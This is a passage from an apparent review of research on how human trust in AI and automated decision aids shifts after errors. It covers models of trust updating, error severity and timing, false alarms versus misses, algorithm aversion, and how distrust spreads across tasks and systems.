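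The most successful model keeps two estimates, a slow one and a fast one. Each moves by a fixed share of the gap between the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and the current estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The user normally reports the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the gap between them is large enough. In one condition, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and the average gap that triggered a switch was 0.31. If both estimates start at 0.80, one error lowers the slow one to 0.78 and the fast one to 0.52. The gap is still too small for a switch, so reported trust barely changes. A second error in a row lowers them to 0.75 and 0.34, and reported trust drops to 0.34. If an aid has stopped working, this quick drop is a better response than the Beta model's, in which a long good record would keep trust high for some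 time.

Even this model leaves much unexplained. In one condition, the aid's accuracy fell from 90% to 70% for a while and then recovered. Nearly half of the clearly classified students in that condition were best described as not learning at all.

Both models also treat every failure as equally bad. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), trust after a robot's failure depended on how severe that failure was, how severe the previous one had been, and how much people had trusted the robot beforehand. The number of earlier failures had no detectable effect once these factors were accounted for. This is hard to reconcile with the Beta model, in which experience reduces the effect of later errors, and with what *Learning From the Slips of Others* (2018) calls the "first failure effect", the idea that the first failure has an especially strong influence on how people treat a system afterwards.

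Guo and Yang also acknowledge that their model assumes the aid's ability stays constant and the user learns at once whether it was right. In conversations with a language model, users rarely learn this at once. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that simple rules based on interaction history had difficulty identifying when users' trust in an AI assistant was high or low.

### Expecting a perfect aid

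The starting values of *a* and *b* can matter as much as anything the aid does. One popular explanation for large drops in trust is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so a single mistake contradicts their whole view of the aid. Researchers call this expectation the perfect automation schema.

*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Merritt and colleagues, 2015) presents a questionnaire that separates high expectations of automation from all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all. The two were only weakly related. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), only all-or-none thinking predicted how far trust fell after errors.

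All-or-none thinking could make a single error lower trust sharply. Suppose a user believes that an aid is either sound, and right 99% of the time, or broken, and right 50% of the time. The user is 95% sure that it is sound, and so expects it to be right about 97% of the time. If the aid then makes a mistake, the probability that it is sound falls, by Bayes' rule, from 95% to about 28%, because a broken aid is 50 times as likely to make one. The user now expects it to be right only about 63% of the time.

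One error lowered the user's trust by 33 points. The user reasoned correctly, but from the flawed assumption that there are only two kinds of aid. Someone who also considered that an aid might be right 90% of the time would have had a less drastic explanation for the error.

The evidence that people generally think this way is mixed. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite studies in which people underestimated the reliability of imperfect aids, which would make sense if they had expected perfection. They also describe an experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers that is harder to explain. The aid was right 75% of the time for everyone, but participants were told 60%, 75% or 90%. Those told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those told 90% came close to the true figure. If high expectations alone made errors so damaging, the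 people told 90% should have underestimated the aid the most.

People do not always start out trusting machines more than other people. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three experiments, on loan decisions, X-ray images and industrial process control. In all three, participants trusted human support more than technical support. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) notes that recent research contradicts the earlier evidence for the schema. Many chatbot users may not expect perfection, since most respondents in Ryser and colleagues' survey had already heard of hallucinations.

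Explaining a large loss of trust by the perfect automation schema also risks being circular. *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* (Gibson, Capiola and colleagues, 2023) describes the schema as high initial expectations combined with low forgiveness after a failure. Since low forgiveness is part of that definition, saying that people lose a lot of trust after an error because they hold the schema comes close to restating the definition. The narrower claim about all-or-none thinking is more useful because researchers can measure that thinking before an error occurs.

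### How trust can fall sharply and still change too little

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found that 240 people revised their beliefs about an AI system's accuracy only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. A sharp drop in trust after one error may therefore not be the overreaction it appears to be.

These findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Researchers who call a drop large usually compare it with the rise after a success, whereas Biswas and colleagues compared each change with the one that Bayes' rule prescribes. In the earlier example with equal weights, the correct changes were a fall of 7.3 points and a rise of 1.8. A user who adjusts by only half as much each time will lose 3.6 points after an error and gain 0.9 after a success. That user still reacts four times as strongly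 to an error as to a success, but adjusts too little after both.

How far trust should fall under Bayes' rule also depends on the person. Biswas and colleagues asked participants in advance what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer, and used the replies to work out how firmly each person held their initial belief. Someone who starts at 80% and says that an error would take them to 60% has a loosely held belief, so their trust should fall by 20 points. If they drop only to 70% after the error, they have lost a lot of trust, but only half as much as Bayes' rule implies.

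A reanalysis in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) found that 67% of participants' reports did not change at all after feedback. The pooled reports moved about half as far as Bayes' rule implies, but those that changed moved about 95% as far. So after the same error, one user may revise their trust by nearly the full amount while two others leave their ratings unchanged, and the mild under-reaction seen in the average would describe none of them.

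These figures describe what people reported, which may differ from what they believed. A participant whose trust fell from 80 to 78 might not bother to move the slider. Selecting only the reports that changed also leaves out the weakest reactions, so the 95% figure does not prove that some people are nearly perfect learners.

The reanalysis fits the idea that expectations shape how people respond to an error. Users were more likely to change their reports when the result was further from what they had expected, and an error is furthest from the expectations of someone who thinks the aid is almost always right. But when Biswas and colleagues compared equally surprising results, people with more trust in the AI were less likely to change their reports. High expectations can therefore make an error more surprising and also make a user slower to accept what it implies.

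Some participants never changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy during a task's 30 trials, even though the results they saw were as surprising as those the others saw. Their estimates stayed an average of 29.5 points away from the AI's actual accuracy. The other participants' estimates started slightly further off, at 30.5 points, but were 21.1 points off by the end.

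## Which errors do the most damage

Users may trust one decision aid much less than another even when both make one mistake in 14 decisions. Their trust depends partly on whether the mistake was on an easy or a hard case, how much harm it could have done, when it happened, and whether the aid raised a false alarm or missed a real problem.

### Failing an easy task

People seem to treat a machine's failure on an easy task as a sign of general incompetence. This is a reasonable way to judge other people, since a pupil who cannot add two-digit numbers will almost certainly fail at algebra. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) cites research showing that people use their own eyesight to guess what an image-recognition system can detect. They therefore underestimate the reliability of a system that fails on images they find easy.

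This reasoning misleads when a machine's strengths differ from a person's. Some language models have miscounted the letters in common words, even though they could summarise vast amounts of text and use dozens of languages. Researchers call this uneven pattern of abilities a "jagged frontier". A user who sees a model miscount letters learns little about how well it translates. Rejecting its translations could mean losing valuable help, because an aid is most useful on tasks that the user finds hard.

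In Müller's first experiment, obvious misses lowered ratings of a simulated AI system more than less obvious ones, but most of the drop came from missing anyone at all. She showed 33 participants sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks, on which the system had marked everyone it detected. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how well the system had done its job. The average was 95 when it marked everyone, 66 when it missed someone who was hard to see and 54 when it missed someone in plain view.

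People can rate a tool lower without becoming less willing to use it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, April 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple row of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, which were the simplest diagrams for some participants and the most complex for others. Everyone then saw a summary that included the percentage of errors.

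Next, participants bid to use the tool on new diagrams. They received $0.50 each time it succeeded. The computer drew a random price for each diagram, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what using the tool is worth to them, so someone who expects it to succeed 60% of the time and does not mind risk should bid $0.30.

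| Hypothesis | Result | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| More errors lower bids | Mean bid of $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five | Yes |
| Errors on easy diagrams lower bids more than errors on hard ones | $0.23 after easy errors and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that chance could explain | No |
| The gap between easy and hard errors is wider after several errors than after one | Gap of $0.01 after several errors and $0.02 after one | No |
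| Easy errors do at least as much damage as two additional hard errors, within a margin of $0.05 | Three easy errors passed this test against five hard ones, but one easy error did not pass against three hard ones | In part |

The number of errors clearly mattered, but their difficulty had no detectable effect on bids. The experiment had a good chance of detecting a gap of about five cents, so a large effect is unlikely, but a small one is possible. Easy errors did slightly more damage than difficult ones to participants' general expectations of how useful AI would be to them.

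Easy errors may also put off people who know little about AI. Anthis and colleagues found that, among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid less than those who saw five hard ones. Perhaps other participants already knew that AI can fail at simple things. The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs a separate test.

The findings suggest that people care less about whether a tool's errors resemble human ones than about whether they can predict them. A calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic and useless at conversation, but people don't distrust it for that. In the experiment, the errors were all at one end of the difficulty range, which made the pattern easy to learn. Scattered errors might damage trust more, but the experiment did not include any.

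One of the main disadvantages of easy errors is that users notice more of them. The experiment also removed this disadvantage, because everyone learned whether each diagram had succeeded. In ordinary use, an aid that fails on easy tasks may lose more trust just because users notice more of its errors.

Participants who saw one error bid only six cents more than those who saw five, although the tool succeeded on 90% of the diagrams for the first group and 50% for the second. If these rates had continued, the chance to use the tool would have been worth $0.45 to the first group and $0.25 to the second. The first group bid as if the tool would work about half the time. They may have had good reasons for caution, since they would have to write the prompts themselves and some of the new diagrams were difficult.

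### One severe mistake

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) studied how much a single mistake can damage trust. They asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting teenagers. Each participant saw 14 images labeled by a simulated AI classifier, said whether they agreed with each label, and then learned the right answer.

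The classifier made at most one mistake, always a false alarm in which it labelled something harmless as dangerous. The mistake came on the first image, the last image or a random one. Another 117 people had judged which false alarms were severe before the experiment. After the last image, participants rated their trust on a 12-item questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Error on first image | Error at random point | Error on last image | No error |
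|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe-error groups | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Mild-error groups | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Mean trust was 3.03 in the severe-error groups and 3.27 in the mild-error groups. These averages understate the effect of a severe error because they include people who saw no error. Without those people, the averages are about 2.9 and 3.3. One participant said of the classifier, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." People who saw a mild error trusted the classifier about as much as people who saw none. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last.

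There is only weak evidence that people are less forgiving of errors in a military setting than in a social media setting. Freel and colleagues conclude that they are, because the differences between individual groups were statistically significant only in the military setting. Compared with no error, a severe error on the last image lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military setting and 0.55 in the social media setting. But a direct test found no significant difference between the settings in the effects of severity and timing.

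After an aid makes a severe error, users have good reason to check similar recommendations more carefully, even if their estimate of its accuracy hardly changes. A severe error is no stronger evidence than a mild one that the aid errs often, but users also have to consider how much harm its errors can do. They can tolerate one wrong recommendation in 14 if each error wastes a minute, but not if each could kill someone.

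People do not always separate how accurate a system is from how harmful its errors could be. Müller told participants that the AI system could not judge danger and that its only task was to detect people, but the position of the missed person still affected ratings more than anything else she varied. The system's average rating was 36 when it missed hard-to-see people on the tracks less than 40 metres from the train, 69 when it missed people at the same distance but off the tracks, and 82 when they were off the tracks and more than 80 metres away.

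The range from 36 to 82 is nearly four times the 12-point difference between hard-to-see and obvious misses. A safety inspector who rated the system this way would be mixing how well it detects people with how dangerous the scene was. Two systems that detect people equally well could then receive very different ratings because one happened to be used in more dangerous scenes.

### Whether early or late errors hurt more

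Freel and colleagues attribute the low trust after a late error to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight. However, they measured trust only once, after the last image. By then, participants who saw the error first had seen 13 correct answers after the error, while those who saw it last had seen none. The early error may have lowered trust just as much at the time. One participant who saw an early error described a change "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

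The difference between early and late errors was also modest. Trust was 2.98 when a severe error came first and 2.72 when it came last, and Freel and colleagues don't list this difference as significant. When they excluded people who saw no error, the overall effect of timing was barely significant.

Other studies conflict on whether early or late errors damage trust more. Freel and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which a robot's failure at the end of a task lowered trust more than a failure at the start or in the middle, and a 2017 experiment in which a robot's severe errors did more damage at the start.

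*Second Chance for a First Impression* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) followed 201 people over three sessions in one week. In each session, participants searched 12 listings twice for the one home that met a client's requirements, and could ask an AI system for a suggestion. The system's advice was either always right or always wrong within a session. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the eight possible sequences of right and wrong sessions, measured trust after each session on a scale from 1 to 7, and compared the groups' average ratings over the three sessions.

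First impressions seemed to matter in the groups that received only one session of right advice. Average trust was higher when that session came first than when it came last, and people whose good session came last did not trust the system significantly more than people who received wrong advice all week. Among the groups that received two good sessions, the order made no significant difference. In the group that had one bad session followed by two good ones, trust rose after each good session.

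Averaging trust ratings over time can make early errors look worse, just as a single rating at the end can for late errors. Suppose two users start with trust at 4 out of 7. Each session of correct advice moves their trust halfway to 6, and each session of wrong advice moves it halfway to 2.

| Advice in the three sessions | Trust after session 1 | Trust after session 2 | Trust after session 3 | Average |
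|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, wrong | 5.00 | 3.50 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 3.00 | 2.50 | 4.25 | 3.25 |

Both users revise their trust in exactly the same way, but which errors appear more damaging depends on whether a researcher compares final or average ratings. The final ratings would suggest that late errors do more damage, because the user whose errors came last ends at 2.75 and the other at 4.25. Comparing the averages would suggest the opposite, because the first session influences all three ratings and the last session influences only one.

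This can explain part, but not all, of the conflict between Freel and colleagues, who used a final rating, and Tolmeijer and colleagues, who used an average. In the example, the order would matter just as much for groups with two good sessions, but Tolmeijer and colleagues found no difference there. They had only about 25 people in each group, so they could have missed a small difference.

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed 40 pictures of insects and similar animals to people who had studied entomology at university for at least a year and to people who knew little about it. A simulated AI system named 19 of the animals correctly and 21 incorrectly. Half of each group saw all the right answers first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust after every five pictures and completed a longer trust questionnaire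 at the end.

Among trained participants, those who saw the wrong answers first gave much lower ratings on average during the task. Across all participants, trained and untrained, the order clearly affected the average ratings (p < 0.001), but its effect on the final questionnaire fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). The evidence of a first impression was therefore weaker on the questionnaire, but timing may not be the only reason, because the questionnaire also asked different questions from the ratings.

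Even after the trained participants had all seen the same 40 pictures, the order in which they saw them still affected how accurate they thought the system had been. One noticed that the system improved towards the end but no longer trusted it, because the early mistakes had been "too scandalous". For people without training, the order made no significant difference to trust. They overestimated the system's accuracy in either order, probably because they could not recognise its errors.

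A rating given at the end can differ from the average of the ratings people gave along the way. Müller's participants rated each of the ten images and then the whole sequence. When the system missed someone in plain view, the image ratings averaged 69, but the overall rating was 54. A few bad moments weighed more heavily in the overall rating than in the image ratings.

Whether an early or a late error should matter more depends on whether the aid has changed. If its accuracy has stayed the same, the order of its results is irrelevant, and a user who gives extra weight to the first or last error will misjudge it. If the developer has updated the aid, or it has begun to receive unfamiliar cases, recent results are a better guide. A user who keeps distrusting an improved aid because of its early mistakes will reject good advice and may never discover the improvement. In Tolmeijer and colleagues'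 study, among people who always received wrong advice, the share who looked at the system's suggestion fell from 54% on the first task to 29% on the last.

### False alarms and misses

False alarms and missed fires both make people trust a smoke detector less, but people respond to them in opposite ways. They learn to ignore a detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast, and to check for smoke themselves if it stays silent during a fire.

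Researchers distinguish how people respond to an alarm from how they respond to its silence. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) calls the first "compliance" and the second "reliance", a word that usually covers any use of advice. The two are somewhat independent, so a person can respond to every alarm and still not feel safe when there is none.

Both responses can be sensible. Suppose two aids each check 1,000 bags, 50 of which contain a banned item. Each aid makes 20 errors and so is right 98% of the time, but the first makes only false alarms and the second only misses.

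| | Aid with 20 false alarms | Aid with 20 misses |
|---|---|---|
| How often an alarm is right | 50 of 70 (71%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| How often silence is right | 930 of 930 (100%) | 950 of 970 (98%) |

A user with calibrated trust would double-check the first aid's alarms but not the bags it passed. With the second aid, the user would act on every alarm and also search some of the bags it passed. Although 98% of those bags contained no banned items, the aid missed 20 of the 50 banned items.

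Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, studied 68 people who monitored simulated drones with a collision warning system. Some systems made mostly false alarms and others mostly misses, and the researchers made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Both lowered trust by a similar amount. Participants responded to alarms more often when the system was prone to misses, and they accepted its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms.

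*The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025) reports that the faulty systems in the experiment were right 70% of the time, and that trust grew during the experiment only among people whose system made no errors. Differences in trust statistically accounted for the effect of errors on people's responses to the system's alarms, but not on their responses when it gave no alarm. A trust questionnaire may therefore be a poor measure of whether people still check cases the aid has not flagged.

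Outside such an experiment, one kind of error is usually easier to notice than the other. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked people to search pictures for a letter T among similar shapes. A simulated AI system drew a box around any T it detected. Participants could catch a false alarm by looking inside the box, but they had to search the whole picture to catch a miss. They caught most of the false alarms but often overlooked a T that the system had missed. In one of the experiments, they found fewer of these missed targets than people who had no aid.

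People notice false alarms more easily than misses, so an aid prone to misses can keep more trust than it deserves. False alarms also take time to check. Matzen and colleagues describe an older experiment in which people monitored a system while doing another task. Participants performed worse when their aid was prone to false alarms than when it was prone to misses, because they had to evaluate every alert.

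Summaries of the older research rank false alarms and misses differently depending on whether they describe behaviour or attitude. According to Matzen and colleagues, people respond to alarms significantly less when an aid is prone to false alarms than when it is prone to misses. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (2025) reports that false alarms typically reduce trust less than misses. The consequences of each error also differ between fields. In pharmacy, a false alarm takes a little of the pharmacist's time, but a missed error could lead to a patient getting the wrong pills.

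Müller's second experiment supports the idea that consequences matter more than the type of error. The AI system's average rating was 79 after false alarms and 65 after misses. But many of the missed people were in the train's path, while almost none of the false alarms were. When Müller compared only errors outside the train's path, misses received significantly lower ratings than false alarms only if the person was close to the train.

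In her third experiment, adding a false alarm to a miss lowered the average rating from 72 to 65, less than half the 16-point drop that false alarms alone caused in the second experiment. A further mistake seemed to matter less once the system had missed a person.

*When Errors Cut Both Ways* (Su, 2026) leaves open whether a mix of false alarms and misses damages trust more than the same number of misses alone. Su had 51 people sort restaurant reviews with an AI system that looked for fake ones. Trust fell further when the system made both kinds of error than when it only missed fakes, but the difference was not statistically significant. With six conditions and so few participants, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

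## AI errors compared with human errors, and the spread of distrust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) claim in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans when both make the same mistake. In their example, a driver who picks a slow route on a hunch will probably excuse the error, but may stop using a navigation app that makes the same one.

### The experiments behind algorithm aversion

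Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They used each applicant's test scores, work experience and other details to predict the applicant's eventual percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model, far simpler than today's AI systems, made predictions from the same data.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. For 15 applicants, one group saw how accurate the model's predictions had been, another saw how accurate their own had been, a third saw both and the fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay for ten more applicants. Each prediction within 5 percentiles of the right answer earned $1. Afterwards, participants estimated how often the model's predictions and their own came that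 close.

| Results seen before choosing | Estimated share of model's predictions within 5 percentiles | Estimated share of own predictions within 5 percentiles | Confidence in model (1 to 5) | Confidence in self (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47% | 37% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Own only | 48% | 27% | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Model's only | 28% | 33% | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Both | 37% | 32% | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Actual share | 18% | 14% | | |

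The actual shares follow from the average bonuses that the two methods would have earned, $1.78 and $1.38 out of $10.

Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, although it would have earned them more. Seeing their own results did not make them significantly less likely to bet on themselves. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had not seen its results, though in one experiment chance could explain the difference.

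Seeing the model's results made participants' trust in it more accurate. People who had not seen the results expected nearly half of its predictions to be close enough, when only 18% were. Those who had seen them gave lower estimates, but made worse choices because they still overestimated themselves. People who saw both the model's results and their own even thought the model was slightly more accurate than they were (37% versus 32%). Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. An algorithm apparently has to seem clearly better before most people will choose it.

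Two later experiments used a different task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. People's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, yet seeing the model's results still made them less likely to choose it. The larger experiment, with 1,036 people, repeated the smaller one because some of the researchers' earlier, similar studies had produced weaker results. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 63% of those who had not seen its results bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

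That experiment also complicates the claim that people learn more from a machine's mistakes than from their own. Participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves 17. Seeing both sets of results roughly halved these expectations, to 16 and 9. The actual figures were 6 for the model and 2 for the participants. But general confidence fell significantly only for the model.

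Pride in one's own judgement cannot fully explain the aversion. In the last experiment, people chose between the model and another participant, and, as before, seeing the model's results made them less likely to choose it. However, people were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was another participant than when it was themselves.

### When people prefer the machine

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference in the six experiments of *Algorithm appreciation*. Lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also had more confidence in the model than in themselves until they saw its errors.

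Testing whether people punish machines more than humans for errors is fairer when both have equally good records. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 quiz questions. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers matched the human and AI partners for accuracy on each topic.

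Participants who never learned the scores thought a human partner had outscored them by 0.8 points and an AI partner by 3.0 points. Others learned the real scores after each set and adjusted their estimates, mostly within the first four to six sets. After all 16 sets, they still rated accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate human ones. Seeing the AI's errors lowered participants' inflated expectations but did not bias them against the AI.

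Studies of other tasks have found mixed results. Jones and colleagues' participants agreed with AI advisers more often than with human ones, and the Greek teachers corrected a harsh grade less when they thought AI had proposed it, but Rieger and colleagues found more trust in human support. These results do not support a general rule that people punish machines more than humans for errors. The studies also used different measures. Kelly and colleagues asked for estimates of accuracy, while Dietvorst and colleagues' main result concerned bets.

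### Anger, trust and willingness to use

A person can be angry about a colleague's careless mistake and still consider the colleague competent, or may delete a faulty app without feeling angry at it. In *Why human mistakes hurt more*, a study of 250 people, Qin, Zhou and Zhong (2025) found that human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether the error was mild or severe. The difference was smaller among people who attributed more "experience" to AI, which in research on how people perceive minds usually means the capacity to feel.

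An organisation that measured only complaints or anger might therefore conclude that people forgive its AI system more readily than they forgive its staff. It would not know whether people still trust the system or intend to use it again.

Willingness to use an aid can also change for reasons other than trust. In three further studies, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people would use an algorithm they knew to be imperfect if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Some people who reject an aid after an error may mainly object to giving up control.

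A machine's appearance and manner may affect whether people treat its error as a malfunction or as bad behaviour. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) had 50 men talk and make decisions with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled. The robot gestured, nodded and made eye contact for half of the men, while for the others it said the same things without moving.

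In one task, participants chose the most useful item for surviving on a desert island, and the robot argued for a different one. The robot behaved well in the first two sessions, but in the third it interrupted people, made irrelevant remarks and defended its suggestions with bad logic. The researchers measured trust with questionnaires, and they measured influence by how often participants changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion.

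Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports that errors cut the robot's influence by more than half and that trust in both versions fell sharply. When the expressive robot erred, participants showed more activity in brain regions involved in reasoning about other minds. Those with higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, trusted that robot less.

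Topoglu and colleagues conclude that an expressive design can make errors disproportionately damaging, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that errors damage trust in general. In *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when it messes up*, written for a wider audience, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) explain that errors reduced trust and influence with both versions of the robot, and that expressiveness changed how participants' brains responded. The analyses linking brain activity to behaviour through oxytocin and trust were exploratory.

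The study used one robot, tested only young men, and had no human partner for comparison. Many of the robot's errors were also breaches of manners, which don't occur when an aid only displays a wrong diagnosis.

### When an AI catches an expert's mistake

Often the person who receives advice doesn't use the AI aid directly, as when a patient sees a doctor who consults one. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with 157 people who played the role of students planning their courses with a human adviser.

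In half the versions, the adviser initially missed that the student had chosen an invalid course. The adviser then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check, or received an automatic correction from the AI. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

In a second experiment, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) replaced the adviser with a technician scanning a patient's leg for blood clots. They asked 166 people to watch a video of the scan and imagine being the patient. The technician made either two errors or none, and always finished with a satisfactory scan. The researchers then analysed the two experiments together.

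| Rating of the human expert, both experiments | Expert made errors | Expert made no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Overall trust (1 to 100) | 68 | 79 |
| Expertise (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Willingness to use the expert again (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 5.6 |

The expert's errors had no detectable effect on trust in the AI. In the scan experiment, participants rated the trustworthiness of an AI that monitored automatically at 5.4 out of 7 when it had corrected errors and 5.1 when there had been none to correct. Chance could explain this difference. Kim and colleagues did not directly test whether the errors affected trust in the expert more than trust in the AI.

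These results concern who loses trust when a person makes a mistake, so they do not show that people are more forgiving of AI errors. The AI was always right. In the scan experiment, it correctly identified the technician's errors or confirmed that the scan was satisfactory, so participants had little reason to trust it less. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants, by contrast, saw the model itself make mistakes. Neither of Kim and colleagues' experiments tested whether a client would blame the AI, the expert or both if the expert passed on wrong advice from the AI.

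The way the AI became involved sometimes affected the expert's reputation. Participants rated the technician's expertise at 5.7 when the AI monitored automatically, 5.0 when the technician asked it for help and 4.6 when the technician used only a reference book. A few comments suggested that some people saw asking for help as a sign of uncertainty, while others saw it as conscientious. The advising experiment showed no such pattern.

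### From one task to another

An error can also lower trust in the same aid on other tasks, including ones it does well. Biswas and colleagues, who found that people revised their beliefs about half as far as Bayes' rule required, tested this with a simulated assistant. Each of the 240 participants used it for three tasks, with ten trials per task. It was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a day's travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and asked participants throughout how likely the AI was to get the next answer right.

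A participant whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next task 3 to 4 points higher. Part of this link could reflect optimism, since some people may rate any AI highly. However, when Biswas and colleagues left participants' earlier beliefs out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate. Optimism is unlikely to explain this second result because they randomized the task order.

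Under-reaction to new evidence makes such distrust last longer. Suppose one user finishes the grammar task thinking that the AI is right 30% of the time, and another finishes thinking 70%. If 3 of every 10 points carry over, the first user will start the picture questions 12 points lower, say at 58% rather than 70%. Suppose also that each user holds this starting estimate as firmly as if it came from ten earlier answers. By Bayes' rule:

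new estimate = (10 × starting estimate + number of right answers) ÷ (10 + number of answers)

The AI now gets nine of ten picture questions right. The first user's new estimate should be (5.8 + 9) ÷ 20, or 74%.

| Estimate after the grammar task | Estimate at start of picture questions | After ten answers, by Bayes' rule | After ten answers, moving half as far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 58% | 74% | 66% |
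| 70% | 70% | 80% | 75% |

If both users fully revised their estimates of the aid's accuracy, the gap between them would shrink from 12 points to 6. If they revised only half as much, the gap would still be 9 points, and both would underestimate the aid's actual accuracy of 90%.

Misplaced trust can spread in the same way. Someone who starts with the picture questions may expect too much of the AI's grammar checking. Such expectations matter because participants who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to let it answer for them.

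To someone who knows little about an assistant, its performance on one task is some evidence of how well its developers built it, so a small carry-over between these tasks seems reasonable. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rational belief because they had set the accuracy of each task separately, but participants did not know that. Participants also distinguished between the tasks. Compared with the grammar task, they raised their estimates by about 7 points more when they moved to travel planning and 9 points more when they moved to picture questions.

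People may also expect an AI's abilities to be more uniform than a person's. Kelly and colleagues' participants expected an AI partner's ability to vary less than a human partner's across art history, video games, cities and mathematics. Someone who expects this will take a failure on one topic as a sign of weakness on the others.

### From one AI system to another

People can come to distrust AI systems they have never tried. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing reactions to AI and human errors. In each setting, people generalised more broadly from an AI's error than from a comparable human one. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its errors.

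Biswas and colleagues describe two similar earlier findings. Richardson and colleagues found that poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. Manoli and colleagues found that people who saw one AI system behave harmfully became more distrustful of all AI systems. Distrust spread less when the harmful agent was human.

In four of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, participants rated humans better than the model at learning from mistakes, at between 3.7 and 3.9 on a scale where 3 meant no difference. Yet human predictions barely improved with practice. In the second experiment, 206 people missed by an average of 29.1 percentiles on 15 predictions with feedback, and by 28.6 on the next ten.

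A belief that AI cannot learn would explain why someone expects a system to repeat its mistake. It would explain why they expect the same mistake from a different system only if they also assume that AI systems are much alike.

An error by one AI tool is sometimes a good reason to distrust others, because many products run on the same underlying model and can inherit its faults. If a legal research tool invents a court case, its users have good reason to doubt a rival tool that runs on the same model. They have less reason to distrust that model's grammar corrections, which don't depend on recalling real cases. Copies of a model also have more similar weaknesses than two doctors do, so it can be sensible to generalise more from an AI's error than from a person's.

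Separate models may make the same mistakes. The blog post *We're All Wrong in the Same Places* describes a comparison of more than 350 models. When models failed, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance, and the best models agreed most. A user who checks one chatbot's answer with another should therefore be less reassured by agreement than if the two made errors independently.

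Shared failures can also affect people who never chose to use an AI system. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) gives the example of a job applicant whose prospects depend on companies that all use the same hiring algorithm. If the algorithm misjudges the applicant, applying to another of those companies may not help.

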